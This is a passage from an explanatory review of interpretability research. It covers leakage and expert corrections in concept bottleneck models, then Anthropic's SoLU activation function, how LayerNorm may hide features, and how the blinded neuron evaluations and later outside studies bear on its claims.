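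The independent CBM did slightly worse than the other two without corrections, but better once all ten concepts were corrected. Its label predictor had trained on true concept values, whereas the other models' label predictors had adapted to predicted ones. If a concept predictor usually scores bone spurs too low, for example, a label predictor trained on its output learns to compensate, and then overestimates the grade when given the true score. A model can therefore respond poorly to corrections without any leakage.

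In a further x-ray experiment, Koh and colleagues lowered the weight on the concept loss from 1 to 0.01. Replacing the joint model's predicted concepts with their true values then slightly increased its error. In another, they replaced the label predictor's three layers with a single linear one, and these corrections helped less, even in the independent CBM, whose label predictor never trains on leaked information. They could not explain the second result.

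Correcting bird attributes was less straightforward, because the sequential and joint label predictors received logits, which have no "true" value. Koh and colleagues set each corrected logit to the 5th percentile of its training values for an absent attribute and to the 95th for a present one. They corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and only when the body part was visible. Corrections improved every model except the joint one, though large gains required correcting several groups of attributes. Corrections did improve a joint model that passed probabilities, but its error without them was higher. So part of the joint model's failure may be due to the arbitrary choice of percentiles. The gains are also optimistic, as Koh and colleagues point out, because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and every bird of a species has the same attributes.

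### How a true value can worsen an answer

Leakage adds another way for corrections to fail. In Havasi and colleagues' example of cats and dogs, the concept predictor scores "fur" above "tail" for a cat and below it for a dog. Suppose it gives a cat 0.96 for "fur" and 0.94 for "tail". If a person confirms both concepts, both scores become 1, and a label predictor that relied on the difference can no longer distinguish cats from dogs. If the person confirms only "tail", its score rises to 1 while "fur" stays at 0.96, and the model predicts "dog". Both concepts were already right and the person entered nothing false, but the new values overwrote the scores whose difference identified the animal.

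Havasi and colleagues tested corrections on the hospital records and the bird photographs, using complete concept sets for both. As they corrected more concepts, the accuracy of the soft sequential and joint models fell quickly, and these models still made mistakes when every concept was correct. The soft independent model and the hard models improved. Havasi and colleagues' own autoregressive model did best on both datasets.

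On birds, the soft models had a linear label predictor and the hard ones did not. Koh and colleagues' x-ray result suggests that this difference alone could make corrections less effective. It cannot explain the whole pattern, though, because the soft independent model also had one and still improved. It is more puzzling that the sequential bird model improved with corrections in Koh and colleagues' experiments but deteriorated in Havasi and colleagues'. Havasi and colleagues describe setting corrected probabilities to 0 or 1 instead of using percentiles, which may account for some of the difference. The evidence against soft scores is strongest for label predictors that learn from predicted concepts, unlike the independent model's.

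### When leaky models respond to corrections

A correction can delete leaked information only if that information is in the concept score it overwrites. Some designs keep it elsewhere. A hybrid CBM, for example, passes the label predictor unnamed units alongside the concept scores, and corrections leave those units unchanged. Koh and colleagues warned that such a side-channel prevents clean corrections because it might carry information about the same concept. A person could then change "black wings" to "no" while the unnamed units still indicated black wings.

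The warning applies more to some side-channels than to others. Havasi and colleagues trained models with side-channels on different subsets of the concepts and compared them with a model trained on the full set. On hospital records, correcting concepts worked equally well in all the models. On birds, it worked less well in models with only one or two groups of concepts, but the gap soon closed. These label predictors were trained with the true concepts, so they did not need to get them from the side-channel.

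Espinosa Zarlenga makes a similar point about leaky models in general. He randomly kept 7 of the 28 groups of bird attributes, leaving 22 of the 112 concepts, and corrected them in several kinds of model. CEMs, probabilistic CBMs and hybrid CBMs with few unnamed units responded to corrections about as well as an independent CBM, or better. Hybrid CBMs with 500 unnamed units, joint CBMs that pass logits and CEMs trained without random corrections hardly responded. With all 112 concepts, these last three also gained from corrections, but less than the independent CBM, and the CEMs among them gained very little. This contradicts Havasi and colleagues, whose joint models got worse with a complete concept set. The two studies used different networks and weights on the concept loss, so neither result holds for every joint model.

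He proposes making leaky models correctable by adding a penalty, L_int, to training. It is the loss on the answer after every predicted concept has been replaced with its true value. This resembles independent training, except that the label predictor also receives any information that remains after the corrections. With a large weight on this penalty, the models that had failed on the incomplete bird data became correctable, including the hybrid with 500 unnamed units. He found the same on four other sets of concepts, but on one of them, scene photographs with about 20 examples per class, he also randomly switched off 75% of the unnamed units during training to prevent memorisation.

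The penalty cannot preserve information that a correction overwrites. When models were given only 9 of the 85 concepts for a set of animal photographs, joint CBMs trained with the penalty were more accurate than independent CBMs before any corrections, but became less accurate as corrections began.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Let R be the part of the model's representation that corrections leave unchanged. Sufficiency means that R contains all the information about the answer that the input has and the annotated concepts lack, or I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Localisation means that a concept's contribution to the answer is in the part of the representation that a correction changes. He proves that minimising L_int maximises I(Y; R | C), but the proof assumes that corrections already replace all of the concept's part. He hypothesises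 that localisation arises because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and it is simpler to use a concept where the correction supplies it than to encode it again elsewhere.

He supports this with a network trained on the penalty and the answer but without a concept loss. He assigned each of the 22 concepts to a neuron and overwrote that neuron with the concept's true value during training. The neurons came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. This shows that the penalty encourages localisation, though far from perfectly. He acknowledges that even benign leakage does not guarantee that corrections work, because that also depends on how the label predictor uses the information.

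### Leakage poisoning

Information that remains after corrections can become harmful. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied corrections on images unlike the training data. Their motivating example is an x-ray that is noisy but still readable enough for an expert to correct the model's mistakes. They added speckled noise to photographs of birds, animals, faces and everyday objects, corrected concepts at random, and compared the results with those for clean images.

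After full correction, a plain CBM was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because once a person has set every score, the label predictor receives only those scores. In a CEM, a correction only selects between two vectors computed from the image. Noise distorts both in ways the label predictor did not encounter in training, and selecting the right one does not remove the distortion. The CEM therefore stayed much less accurate on noisy images even when every concept was correct. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and their co-authors call this leakage poisoning.

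They judge corrections against a minimum standard. When a person has supplied the true values of some concepts, the model should do at least as well as the best possible classifier that sees only those values. A model that falls below this standard would do better if it ignored the image and used only those values. Of the designs that stay accurate with incomplete concept sets, only their own, MixCEM, usually met the standard on noisy images.

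MixCEM represents each concept state, present or absent, by a fixed vector that is the same for every image, plus a vector r(x) computed from the image. It multiplies r(x) by 1 − H(p), where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its entropy in bits. The image's contribution therefore counts in full when p is 0 or 1 and vanishes when p is 0.5. This helps on unfamiliar images, where concept predictions tend to be less certain. Training also rewards correct answers from the fixed vectors and true concepts alone.

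The design reduced the damage but did not remove it. With 5% of pixels corrupted and a quarter of the bird concepts available, MixCEM identified 29.7% of the species correctly before corrections, compared with 24.1% for the CEM. Both scored over 74% on clean photographs. MixCEM also fell below the minimum standard on everyday objects and, briefly, on faces, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute to unreliable concept labels. They add that if noise makes a concept unreadable even to an expert, nobody can correct it, and the poisoning may remain.

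Leakage poisoning thus requires both an unfamiliar input and extra information that remains after corrections. In a plain soft CBM, corrections can instead delete information that would have been useful on familiar images. Once all the model's concepts are correct, this deletion protects it from noise.

### Correcting only some of the concepts

People who use these models will rarely check a hundred concepts, so Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, also study what happens before every concept has been corrected. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts as the average loss on the answer after the correction minus the average loss before it. Endpoint harm is the harm of correcting every concept, and partial harm is the harm of correcting only some.

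They first prove that Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions don't prevent harm. Their proof uses an invented model with one named concept C and one missing factor U, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct answer is C + bU, where b is larger than 1. The model predicts C wrongly with probability p. It also has an unnamed unit Z, which is 1 if the *predicted* concept differs from U and 0 otherwise. The label predictor recovers U by comparing Z with the concept score.

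Suppose b is 10, C is 1 and U is 0, so the correct answer is 1. The model wrongly predicts C as 0. Since the prediction matches U, Z is 0. The label predictor correctly infers that U is 0 and answers 0, which is off by 1. A person then corrects the concept to 1. Z is still 0, which indicates that the concept and U are equal, so the label predictor infers that U is 1 and answers 11, which is off by 10. In general, the correction raises the average squared error from p to b²p. Localisation holds exactly in this model, and the shortfall in sufficiency approaches zero as p does, but increasing b can make the harm arbitrarily large.

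In the theorem, the correction makes errors larger but not more frequent, since the answer is wrong with probability p both before and after it. The error can grow without limit only because the answers can. Training with L_int would steer the model away from this solution, since a unit that recorded U would give perfect answers after correction. The theorem still establishes that the two conditions are not enough by themselves.

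To test whether L_int is enough in practice, Verghese and colleagues trained 10,500 hybrid CBMs on artificial data with five named concepts and between 2 and 15 hidden ones. They checked all 120 orders in which a person could correct the five named concepts. Without L_int, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. L_int removed the endpoint harm on average, but partial harm remained. Endpoint harm and the share of harmful orders rose as the hidden concepts became more important to the answer, but the largest partial harm did not.

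For birds, they drew up 80 lists of 50 attributes each, varying in how much the lists left out. They used labels for individual photographs, not species-level ones. For each list, they trained hybrid CBMs with 32 unnamed units on image features from CLIP and tried 512 random orders of correction. L_int lowered the average endpoint harm from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so full correction now helped slightly, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through at least one harmful state. They then added a second penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss. This cut the share to 51.4%, while species accuracy stayed at about 78%.

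The harms behind the 91.2% figure are tiny. A state counted as harmful if it raised the average loss by more than 0.00000001. With L_int alone, the largest partial harm found for each list averaged 0.0054, roughly the effect of lowering the right species' probability from 70% to 69.6%. An average over 2,374 test photographs can hide larger harm to individual ones, and the study does not report how often a correction turned a right answer into a wrong one.

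The benefit of corrections was just as small. With L_int, supplying the true values of all 50 concepts improved the average loss by only 0.0019. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrids gained much more, but his corrections used species-level labels, which are more informative because they include attributes that the photograph doesn't show. Labels for individual photographs are noisier and closer to what a user could supply.

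### The case that leakage does not spoil explanations

Most people in this dispute have a design to defend. Havasi and colleagues built the autoregressive and side-channel models that they recommend over soft CBMs, and Almudévar and colleagues built the minimal CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga helped invent the CEM and MixCEM, both designed to leak, and L_int is his own remedy. But his main example is a hybrid CBM, a design he credits to Mahinpei and colleagues, who are among the critics. People from both camps wrote the study of partial corrections, including Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, who worked with Parisini on the CTL and ICL leakage scores. The study also introduces a remedy.

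Espinosa Zarlenga disputes the claim that leakage makes a model uninterpretable. He accepts that leakage can weaken corrections, and he sets aside the worry that it lets a model exploit accidental correlations, on the grounds that all neural networks share this problem. His argument has four steps.

*Real concept sets are incomplete.* Annotating every image is expensive, and nobody can foresee all the concepts a task will need. Other AI models can suggest and label concepts, but the resulting CBMs still tend to be less accurate than standard networks. He takes this as a sign that information is missing.

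The critics largely agree that concept sets are incomplete, which is why Havasi and colleagues built a side-channel. But a CBM's lower accuracy does not prove that its concepts are incomplete. Havasi's hard CBMs fell short even with complete concept sets, because they predicted each concept separately. Some tasks also come close to completeness. Doctors grade arthritis by an agreed list of signs, and the knee CBMs, with ten concepts, matched a standard network. The incomplete bird task is artificial, because Espinosa Zarlenga made it by discarding most of a complete list. Incompleteness is plausible for many tasks, but it needs to be checked for each one.

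*Leakage preserves accuracy.* If the concepts lack information needed for the answer, the model has to get it elsewhere. The table shows species accuracy in per cent with full and shortened lists of concepts, as reported in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*.

| Model | Birds, all concepts | Birds, a quarter | Animals, all concepts | Animals, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 71.2 | 71.4 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
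| Joint CBM | 71.0 | 56.5 | 87.5 | 76.3 |
| CEM | 76.7 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| MixCEM | 76.5 | 74.5 | 89.9 | 88.7 |

The plain CBM lost 11 to 15 percentage points when the concept list shrank, while the CEM and MixCEM lost about two at most. This step is sound for images like the training data. The critics' best reply is that the extra information need not be encoded in the named concepts, as Havasi and colleagues' side-channel showed. Espinosa Zarlenga classes side-channels as leakage too, so the two positions are closer than they look. Both allow extra information if it stays separate from what a person corrects. They differ on whether a user should be able to switch it off. Havasi and colleagues think partial explanations suffice when accuracy matters most, but that some applications require an answer based on the named concepts alone.

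*Leaky models do not score lower on the usual measures of interpretability.* Espinosa Zarlenga compares two models trained on the 22 bird concepts. One is an independent CBM, his example of a model with minimal leakage, and the other is the hybrid with 500 unnamed units, trained with L_int. The hybrid identified the species correctly 73.3% of the time, against 47.6% for the independent CBM. The two predicted the concepts almost equally well, with average AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. The hybrid's accuracy was also higher when averaged over all stages of correction.

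He also compared how the models use the concepts. Both have a linear label predictor, so each species has one weight for every unit. For each species, he listed the five units with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.31 of the hybrid's five were also in the independent CBM's list, although the hybrid had 522 units in total. Two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, which is not significantly different from 4.31. Without L_int, the hybrid shared only 2.01. He asks why the hybrid shouldn't count as interpretable if the independent CBM does.

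The critics can answer that these measures do not address their complaint. Concept accuracy covers only the 22 named units and would be the same however much information passed through the other 500. The model's response to corrections shows that it uses the concepts, but not that it uses only them. The list of top weights leaves out 517 of the hybrid's 522 units, and many small weights can together outweigh a few large ones. The sizes of the weights are also hard to compare, because concept scores lie between 0 and 1 while the unnamed units have no fixed range.

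The comparison of weights misses a large difference in how the two models answer. The hybrid was right about 26 percentage points more often, so the models must have given different answers for at least that share of the photographs. Because their lists of important concepts were nearly the same, the lists cannot explain why the hybrid answered as it did on those photographs. A simple check would be to hold the 500 unnamed units at their average values and count how many answers change.

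The claim that leakage does harm can be tested if critics define interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that they rarely do, and that their claim is unfalsifiable in incomplete settings if finding no loss on any of the usual measures doesn't count against it. This is a fair objection to anyone who calls leaky models "uninterpretable" without saying what that means. One testable version of the claim is that a reader who knows the displayed concepts predicts a leaky model's answers less accurately than those of a model without leakage. Researchers could test this by training a classifier to predict the model's answers from its yes-or-no concepts, or by asking people to do it. Skirzyński and colleagues ran a related test when they replaced concept scores with the model's own rounded answers and measured the change in accuracy.

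Espinosa Zarlenga anticipates part of this reply, saying that with an incomplete concept set, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. But this confuses the model's answer with the correct answer. A hard CBM that lacks important concepts will often be wrong, but its answer still depends only on the concepts it predicts, so a reader can trace how it made the mistake. Its explanation is therefore complete, unlike the hybrid's.

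His last argument is practical. He says that a partial explanation is still useful, that experts often give only partial reasons themselves, and that a model without leakage would explain no more while being much less accurate. That is reasonable if readers know the explanation is partial, but the danger is that they take it as complete. Suppose a hybrid knee model predicts no bone spurs and a normal joint space, but grades the arthritis as severe because of information in its unnamed units. A doctor who knows about those units would look at the x-ray again. One who doesn't might assume that the model weighs the signs oddly, or might trust a grade based on a mark left by the scanner. When the concepts agree with the grade, the doctor has no reason to suspect that anything else contributed.

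Mahinpei and colleagues describe interpretations of leaky models as "misleading", but neither they nor Espinosa Zarlenga tested what readers conclude from them. A warning would be easy to add to some designs. For example, a reader can switch Havasi and colleagues' side-channel on and off to see when the unnamed information changes the result. An ordinary soft CBM has no such switch, because the extra information is part of the concept scores.

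## SoLU, an activation function meant to make neurons readable

Unlike a concept bottleneck model, the softmax linear unit (SoLU) needs no list of concepts. It changes only the formula for a neuron's activation, in the hope that each neuron of a language model will come to respond to one thing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed it in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), a few months before several of them published *Toy Models of Superposition*. They had made very little progress in understanding the feedforward layers of language models, and they blamed polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

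### How SoLU favours one large activation

Each neuron in a feedforward layer receives a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, and the activation function turns this number into the neuron's activation. Many transformers use GeLU, which is close to x·sigmoid(1.7x). It multiplies each number by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on that number alone. SoLU(x) = x·softmax(x) replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, whose factors depend on the whole layer. For neuron i,

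SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

The factors are positive and add up to 1, so the neurons with the largest numbers get most of the total. In a layer of four neurons, SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). It barely changes (4, 0, 0, 0), which becomes about (3.79, 0, 0, 0), but it cuts (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). GeLU would turn each of those 1s into about 0.85.

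A feature with its own neuron therefore passes through nearly intact, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks. When features share a neuron, it is also hard for later layers to separate them, because x·exp(x) grows much faster than x. It is 2.7 when x is 1 and 14.8 when x is 2, so if two features each add 1 to the same neuron, its response to both is more than five times its response to either alone, before the softmax divides by the layer's total.

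### What LayerNorm puts back

In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models predicted text only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and performance dropped most in the largest models. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after the SoLU. A LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. The weights and offsets are the same for every input, so the example below ignores them.

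With the LayerNorm, SoLU no longer hurt performance. Elhage and colleagues trained SoLU models and ordinary ones at sizes from about 10 million to 50 billion parameters. Each SoLU model did as well as an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. On seven sets of test questions, the two kinds performed about equally overall, with SoLU ahead on arithmetic and behind on general knowledge. Training took less than 1% longer. These results are solid for the models they trained, and SoLU may have been at a slight disadvantage, since nobody had tuned the training settings for it.

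The way the LayerNorm restored performance is a problem. The table shows two inputs passing through the layer, one concentrated in a single neuron and one spread over four. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Stage | Concentrated | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| After SoLU | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) |
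| Length after SoLU | 3.79 | 0.63 |
| After LayerNorm | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Length after LayerNorm | 2 | 2 |

SoLU makes the spread-out vector six times shorter than the concentrated one. The LayerNorm then gives both vectors the same length and returns the spread-out one to exactly (1, −1, 1, −1), so it reaches the next layer as if SoLU had never suppressed it.

The recovery is exact only because half of this pattern's entries have one value and half have another. An input of (2, 1, −1, −2) comes out as about (1.70, −0.24, −0.74, −0.72), which is back to full size, but its last two entries are now almost equal. An input of (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes all zeros, because the LayerNorm subtracts the mean. The LayerNorm generally restores the size of a suppressed pattern, but the pattern's shape can change. A network could still learn to use spread-out patterns that survive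 this distortion.

Elhage and colleagues suspect that this creates two tiers of features. Features aligned with single neurons dominate whenever they are present, and the others have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active. The table's two inputs fit this pattern when added together. SoLU and LayerNorm turn their sum, (5, −1, 1, −1), into about (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58). The concentrated feature comes through as before, and almost nothing remains of the spread-out one.

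LayerNorm also cancels part of SoLU. Dividing a whole vector by a positive number doesn't change its LayerNorm, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that software adds to avoid division by zero. The softmax's denominator is such a number, so

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x·exp(x) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)) = LN(x·exp(x)).

As Elhage and colleagues point out, the denominator has no effect on what the model computes. They could have trained the same network with the activation function x·exp(x) and switched to SoLU afterward. It does change the activations that a researcher sees, because Elhage and colleagues read them before the LayerNorm. Suppose one of four neurons receives an input of 4 and the others receive 0. Its SoLU activation is 3.79. If a second neuron also receives 4, the first neuron's activation drops to 1.96, though its own input has not changed. With x·exp(x), it would be 218 both times. SoLU therefore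 ranks a text higher for a neuron when few other neurons are strongly active, and this ranking determines which texts a person reads when judging the neuron.

Any interpretability gain could therefore have two sources. The steep function x·exp(x) followed by a LayerNorm may lead the network to learn different neurons. The denominator may also make the same neurons look cleaner, by shrinking their activations except where they dominate their layer.

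### Six hundred and sixty neurons

To measure the gain, three of the paper's authors judged neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, the evaluator saw about 20 passages, each a few paragraphs long, containing words that strongly activated the neuron. Shades of red showed how strongly. The evaluator had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase relating to music, explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. If so, the neuron counted as interpretable.

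They did this for models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, taking 60 neurons from the ordinary model and 60 from the SoLU model at each size. They took another 60 from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. They took none from a model with SoLU alone, so the blinded test covered SoLU only in combination with the LayerNorm.

Up to 40 layers, the evaluators judged about 35% of the ordinary models' neurons interpretable and about 60% of the SoLU models'. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%. With so few neurons, some of these differences could be chance. The standard error of a difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₂, each based on 60 neurons, is

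√(p₁(1 − p₁)/60 + p₂(1 − p₂)/60).

At 64 layers the standard error of the difference is √(0.33 × 0.67/60 + 0.42 × 0.58/60), or about 0.088. The difference of 9 percentage points is about one standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −8 to +26 points. The result is therefore compatible with no gain in the largest model, and only just compatible with the full 25-point gain of the smaller ones.

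The smaller models give much firmer evidence. Elhage and colleagues found a gain of 25 points at four model sizes, and that gain is nearly three standard errors at a single size. Pooling the four sizes gives 240 neurons of each kind and a standard error of about 4 points, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Elhage and colleagues describe a "sharp transition" in the gain at around 50 billion parameters, the size of the 64-layer model. The gain at 64 layers is 16 points below the gain at the smaller sizes, but the standard error of that difference is about 10 points, too large to establish a sharp transition. The SoLU models' own share fell from about 60% to 42%, a drop of about two and a half standard errors, which is less likely to be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a person cannot recognise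 in two minutes, or that something about training deep models weakens SoLU's effect.

The model with only the extra LayerNorm scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model. It is a better baseline for SoLU than the ordinary models, which lacked that LayerNorm, and SoLU's gain over it is only about 12 points. That gain was measured at one model size and is less than one and a half standard errors. The LayerNorm's own contribution, also about 12 points, is just as uncertain. The test shows that SoLU and the LayerNorm together raised the share of neurons that passed, but not how much each contributed.

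The evaluators also disagreed about the size of the effect. Two found about 40% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable, while the third found about 20% and 60%. When they compared notes afterward, the third evaluator seemed to have been less willing to ignore small activations. Elhage and colleagues mention that the true effect might be larger under a stricter definition of interpretability, but they hesitate to infer much from this. The larger gap could also be an artifact, because SoLU shrinks small activations and the LayerNorm can then enlarge them again. A strict evaluator who looks at activations before the LayerNorm will therefore tend to favour SoLU.

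An evaluator who spends two minutes looking at a neuron's strongest activations can wrongly judge it interpretable or wrongly judge it uninterpretable. A neuron that seems to respond to a word may respond to only some of its occurrences, and the evaluators saw few passages where the word appeared but the neuron stayed inactive. A neuron with a clear function can also fail the test. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in an ordinary language model that raises the probability of "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who saw only those inputs might call the neuron polysemantic, even though it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

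For this reason, the absolute percentages mean little outside the paired comparison. Cammarata recalls that an automated study at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, far below the 35% that Elhage and colleagues found in ordinary models. The two studies used different models as well as different measures, but the size of the gap suggests that the choice of measure matters a great deal.

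### What the SoLU neurons looked like

Besides the blinded test, Elhage and colleagues explored the SoLU models informally. Their best-supported interpretation is of a neuron in the one-layer model that responds to base64 text, which encodes data as strings of mixed letters and digits. Apart from the complication of LayerNorm, a neuron in a one-layer model can affect the prediction only directly, so they could read from its outgoing weights which tokens (words or pieces of words) it makes more likely. The neuron made random mixed-case strings more likely and common English words less likely. This is stronger evidence than a list of texts that activate the neuron, because it also shows how the neuron affects predictions.

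In larger models, early neurons often joined pieces of words into meaningful units. One responded to the final piece of "Trend|ing", and three others each responded to "die" in a different language: German, Dutch or Afrikaans. Neurons in the middle layers tended to be more abstract, such as one that responded to numbers only when they counted people. Late neurons often did the reverse of the early ones. One responded to "st" and made "rag" more likely to follow, as in "st|rag|glers".

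Elhage and colleagues say they had been unable to find most of these things in ordinary models, and had made little progress in understanding the first feedforward layer despite a lot of effort. However, they chose the examples because they were interesting, and did not systematically look for the same neurons in ordinary models. They also say they are not very confident in most of their readings.

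### The neuron for "left" and "right"

Because of the LayerNorm problem, the researchers looked beyond the strongest activations and compared texts at many levels of activation, before and after the LayerNorm. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, they had the strong impression that many more texts failed to fit the interpretation after the LayerNorm, especially at weaker activations.

One author then checked a single neuron in more detail. It responded to "left" and "right", particularly as adjectives for parts of the body. The author sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. At low activations, unrelated texts were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, and the author knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which from after. Elhage and colleagues still found the effect so striking that they believe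 it is real.

The earlier arithmetic shows how this can happen. Before the LayerNorm, the first neuron's activation is 3.79 for the concentrated input and 0.44 for the spread-out one, almost nine times smaller. After the LayerNorm, the values are 1.73 and 1. A researcher who sorts texts by the activation before the LayerNorm would rank the spread-out input far below the concentrated one, but the next layer receives the values after the LayerNorm. The mechanism is certain because it follows from the formula, but it is much less clear how much trained models depend on it, since the direct evidence is one neuron and a general impression.

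Elhage and colleagues disclosed all this themselves. They write in their abstract that SoLU may make some features more interpretable by "hiding" others, which become harder to interpret than before. Anthropic repeats the warning on its page about the research. They also warn that a person who looked only at SoLU activations could wrongly believe they understood every feature. They still judge SoLU favourably overall, because researchers can now understand more neurons than before. That judgment is reasonable for someone who wants to discover what kinds of features exist, but less reassuring for someone who wants to be sure that a model contains nothing unexpected, because the features SoLU hides are the ones that person would most need to find.

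They also took these results as evidence for superposition. Performance fell when SoLU discouraged superposition and recovered when the LayerNorm allowed it again, as the hypothesis would predict. But they had added the LayerNorm to fix problems with the scale of the activations and make training easier, and that could explain some or all of the recovery. They call the evidence circumstantial, which seems right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It adds that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features.

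### The caveat about strong activations

After publication, Elhage and colleagues added a note to the paper saying that they had become more pessimistic about their measure. They explain that strong activations show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it is strongly active. They had hoped that this would usually indicate whether the neuron was monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, at least when researchers design models so that strong activations are monosemantic. They call the measure "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments" aimed at monosemantic models.

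The note affects the main result because SoLU is such an experiment. It enlarges the gap between strong and weak activations, and the evaluators looked at the strong ones. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to "left" and weakly to a hundred unrelated things. In an ordinary model, some of the unrelated texts might be among the top 20, and the neuron would fail the test. SoLU could push those texts far enough down the ranking for the neuron to pass, even if the neuron still responded to as many things as before.

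The blinded result still stands. People who spent a minute or two with a neuron's strongest activations found a plausible rule more often in SoLU models of up to 40 layers. The note withdraws the inference that these neurons are closer to monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues had warned from the start that they were measuring only whether a neuron looked interpretable at first glance, but they had still expected neurons that looked interpretable to be closer to monosemantic.

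No outside critic forced the change. The note refers readers to *Towards Monosemanticity*, a later paper from the same laboratory, which examines the full range of a neuron's activations and argues that sparse architectures do not by themselves make neurons monosemantic. Anthropic's page about the SoLU research still gives only the original abstract, which mentions the hidden features but not the problem with the measure.

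Weak activations are still disputed in ordinary models too. Cammarata says the estimated share of neurons with one main function depends heavily on how far down the range of activations one looks. But in Cammarata's examples, the weaker activations are mostly related to the strong ones. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. If that is typical, strong activations may be a fair guide to an ordinary neuron but a poor guide to a SoLU neuron, because SoLU is designed to separate strong activations from weak ones.

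### Outside tests

Researchers outside Anthropic have used SoLU in several studies, but none of those described here repeated the blinded comparison or tested whether people find SoLU neurons easier to read than ordinary ones. Three of the studies used small models from Neel Nanda, a co-author of the SoLU paper, so they are only partly independent.

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing readability in *Neuron to Graph*. They wrote a program that describes each neuron by the tokens that activate it and the context those tokens need, and ran it on every neuron of a six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 neurons per layer. The program built each description from ten texts that strongly activated the neuron, then used it to predict where the neuron would be active in ten others. They scored the predictions with F1, which penalizes both missed activations and false alarms and has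 a perfect score of 1.

The average score was 0.68 in the first layer and fell steadily to 0.37 in the last. A simple list of tokens that had activated the neuron before scored 0.53 in the first layer and 0.27 in the last. The program matches exact tokens, so it would do badly on a neuron that responded to one abstract idea in many wordings. The low scores in later layers therefore don't prove that those neurons are polysemantic.

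Foote and colleagues also show a SoLU neuron that responds to three unrelated phrases, one each in Dutch, English and Swedish. The phrases came from strongly activating texts or variations on them, so SoLU does not make every neuron monosemantic even at high activations, where it should work best. Foote and colleagues chose a SoLU model because they expected its neurons to be easier to describe, but they did not run the program on an ordinary model for comparison, so their scores don't measure how much SoLU improves interpretability. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that changing the studied model's activation function improved the scores of automated explanations. That supports the general idea behind SoLU more than it supports SoLU in particular.

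In a hackathon project, *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) looked for the hidden features themselves in a one-layer SoLU model. They reasoned that if the LayerNorm revives suppressed features, some neurons with low activations before it should still matter a lot to the prediction. They removed the post-LayerNorm values corresponding to the lowest 10% of activations and measured how much worse the model's predictions became, but found no group of unexpectedly important neurons. They also examined positions in the text where the layer mattered but no single neuron stood out, and found that the LayerNorm enlarged the activations there no more than elsewhere.

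They found no compelling evidence, concluded that the question remained open, and warned that they had not checked the results carefully. Another weakness is that the first experiment looked for individual neurons with a large effect. A feature spread over hundreds of neurons might depend only slightly on each one, so removing a whole pattern of activations would be a better test. This null result does little to weaken the argument from the formula, but none of these studies measured how much hidden information a SoLU model uses.

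Lad and Kostolansky (2023), in *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, report a result from very small networks that seems at first to contradict SoLU's purpose. They trained the networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, as in *Toy Models of Superposition*. With SoLU and no LayerNorm, the networks used superposition regardless of how sparse the features were. With 200 very sparse features and 20 dimensions, their measure gave nearly 20 features per dimension for the SoLU network, which cannot be a literal count because there were only ten features for each dimension.

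More importantly, these networks apply the activation function to the reconstructed output and have none in the compressed layer, where the superposition occurs. SoLU therefore pushed the output toward a single large value, although the correct output was a list of independent values. Lad and Kostolansky themselves note that SoLU suits this task badly. In a language model, SoLU acts on the hidden neurons, so the experiment doesn't test what Elhage and colleagues proposed.

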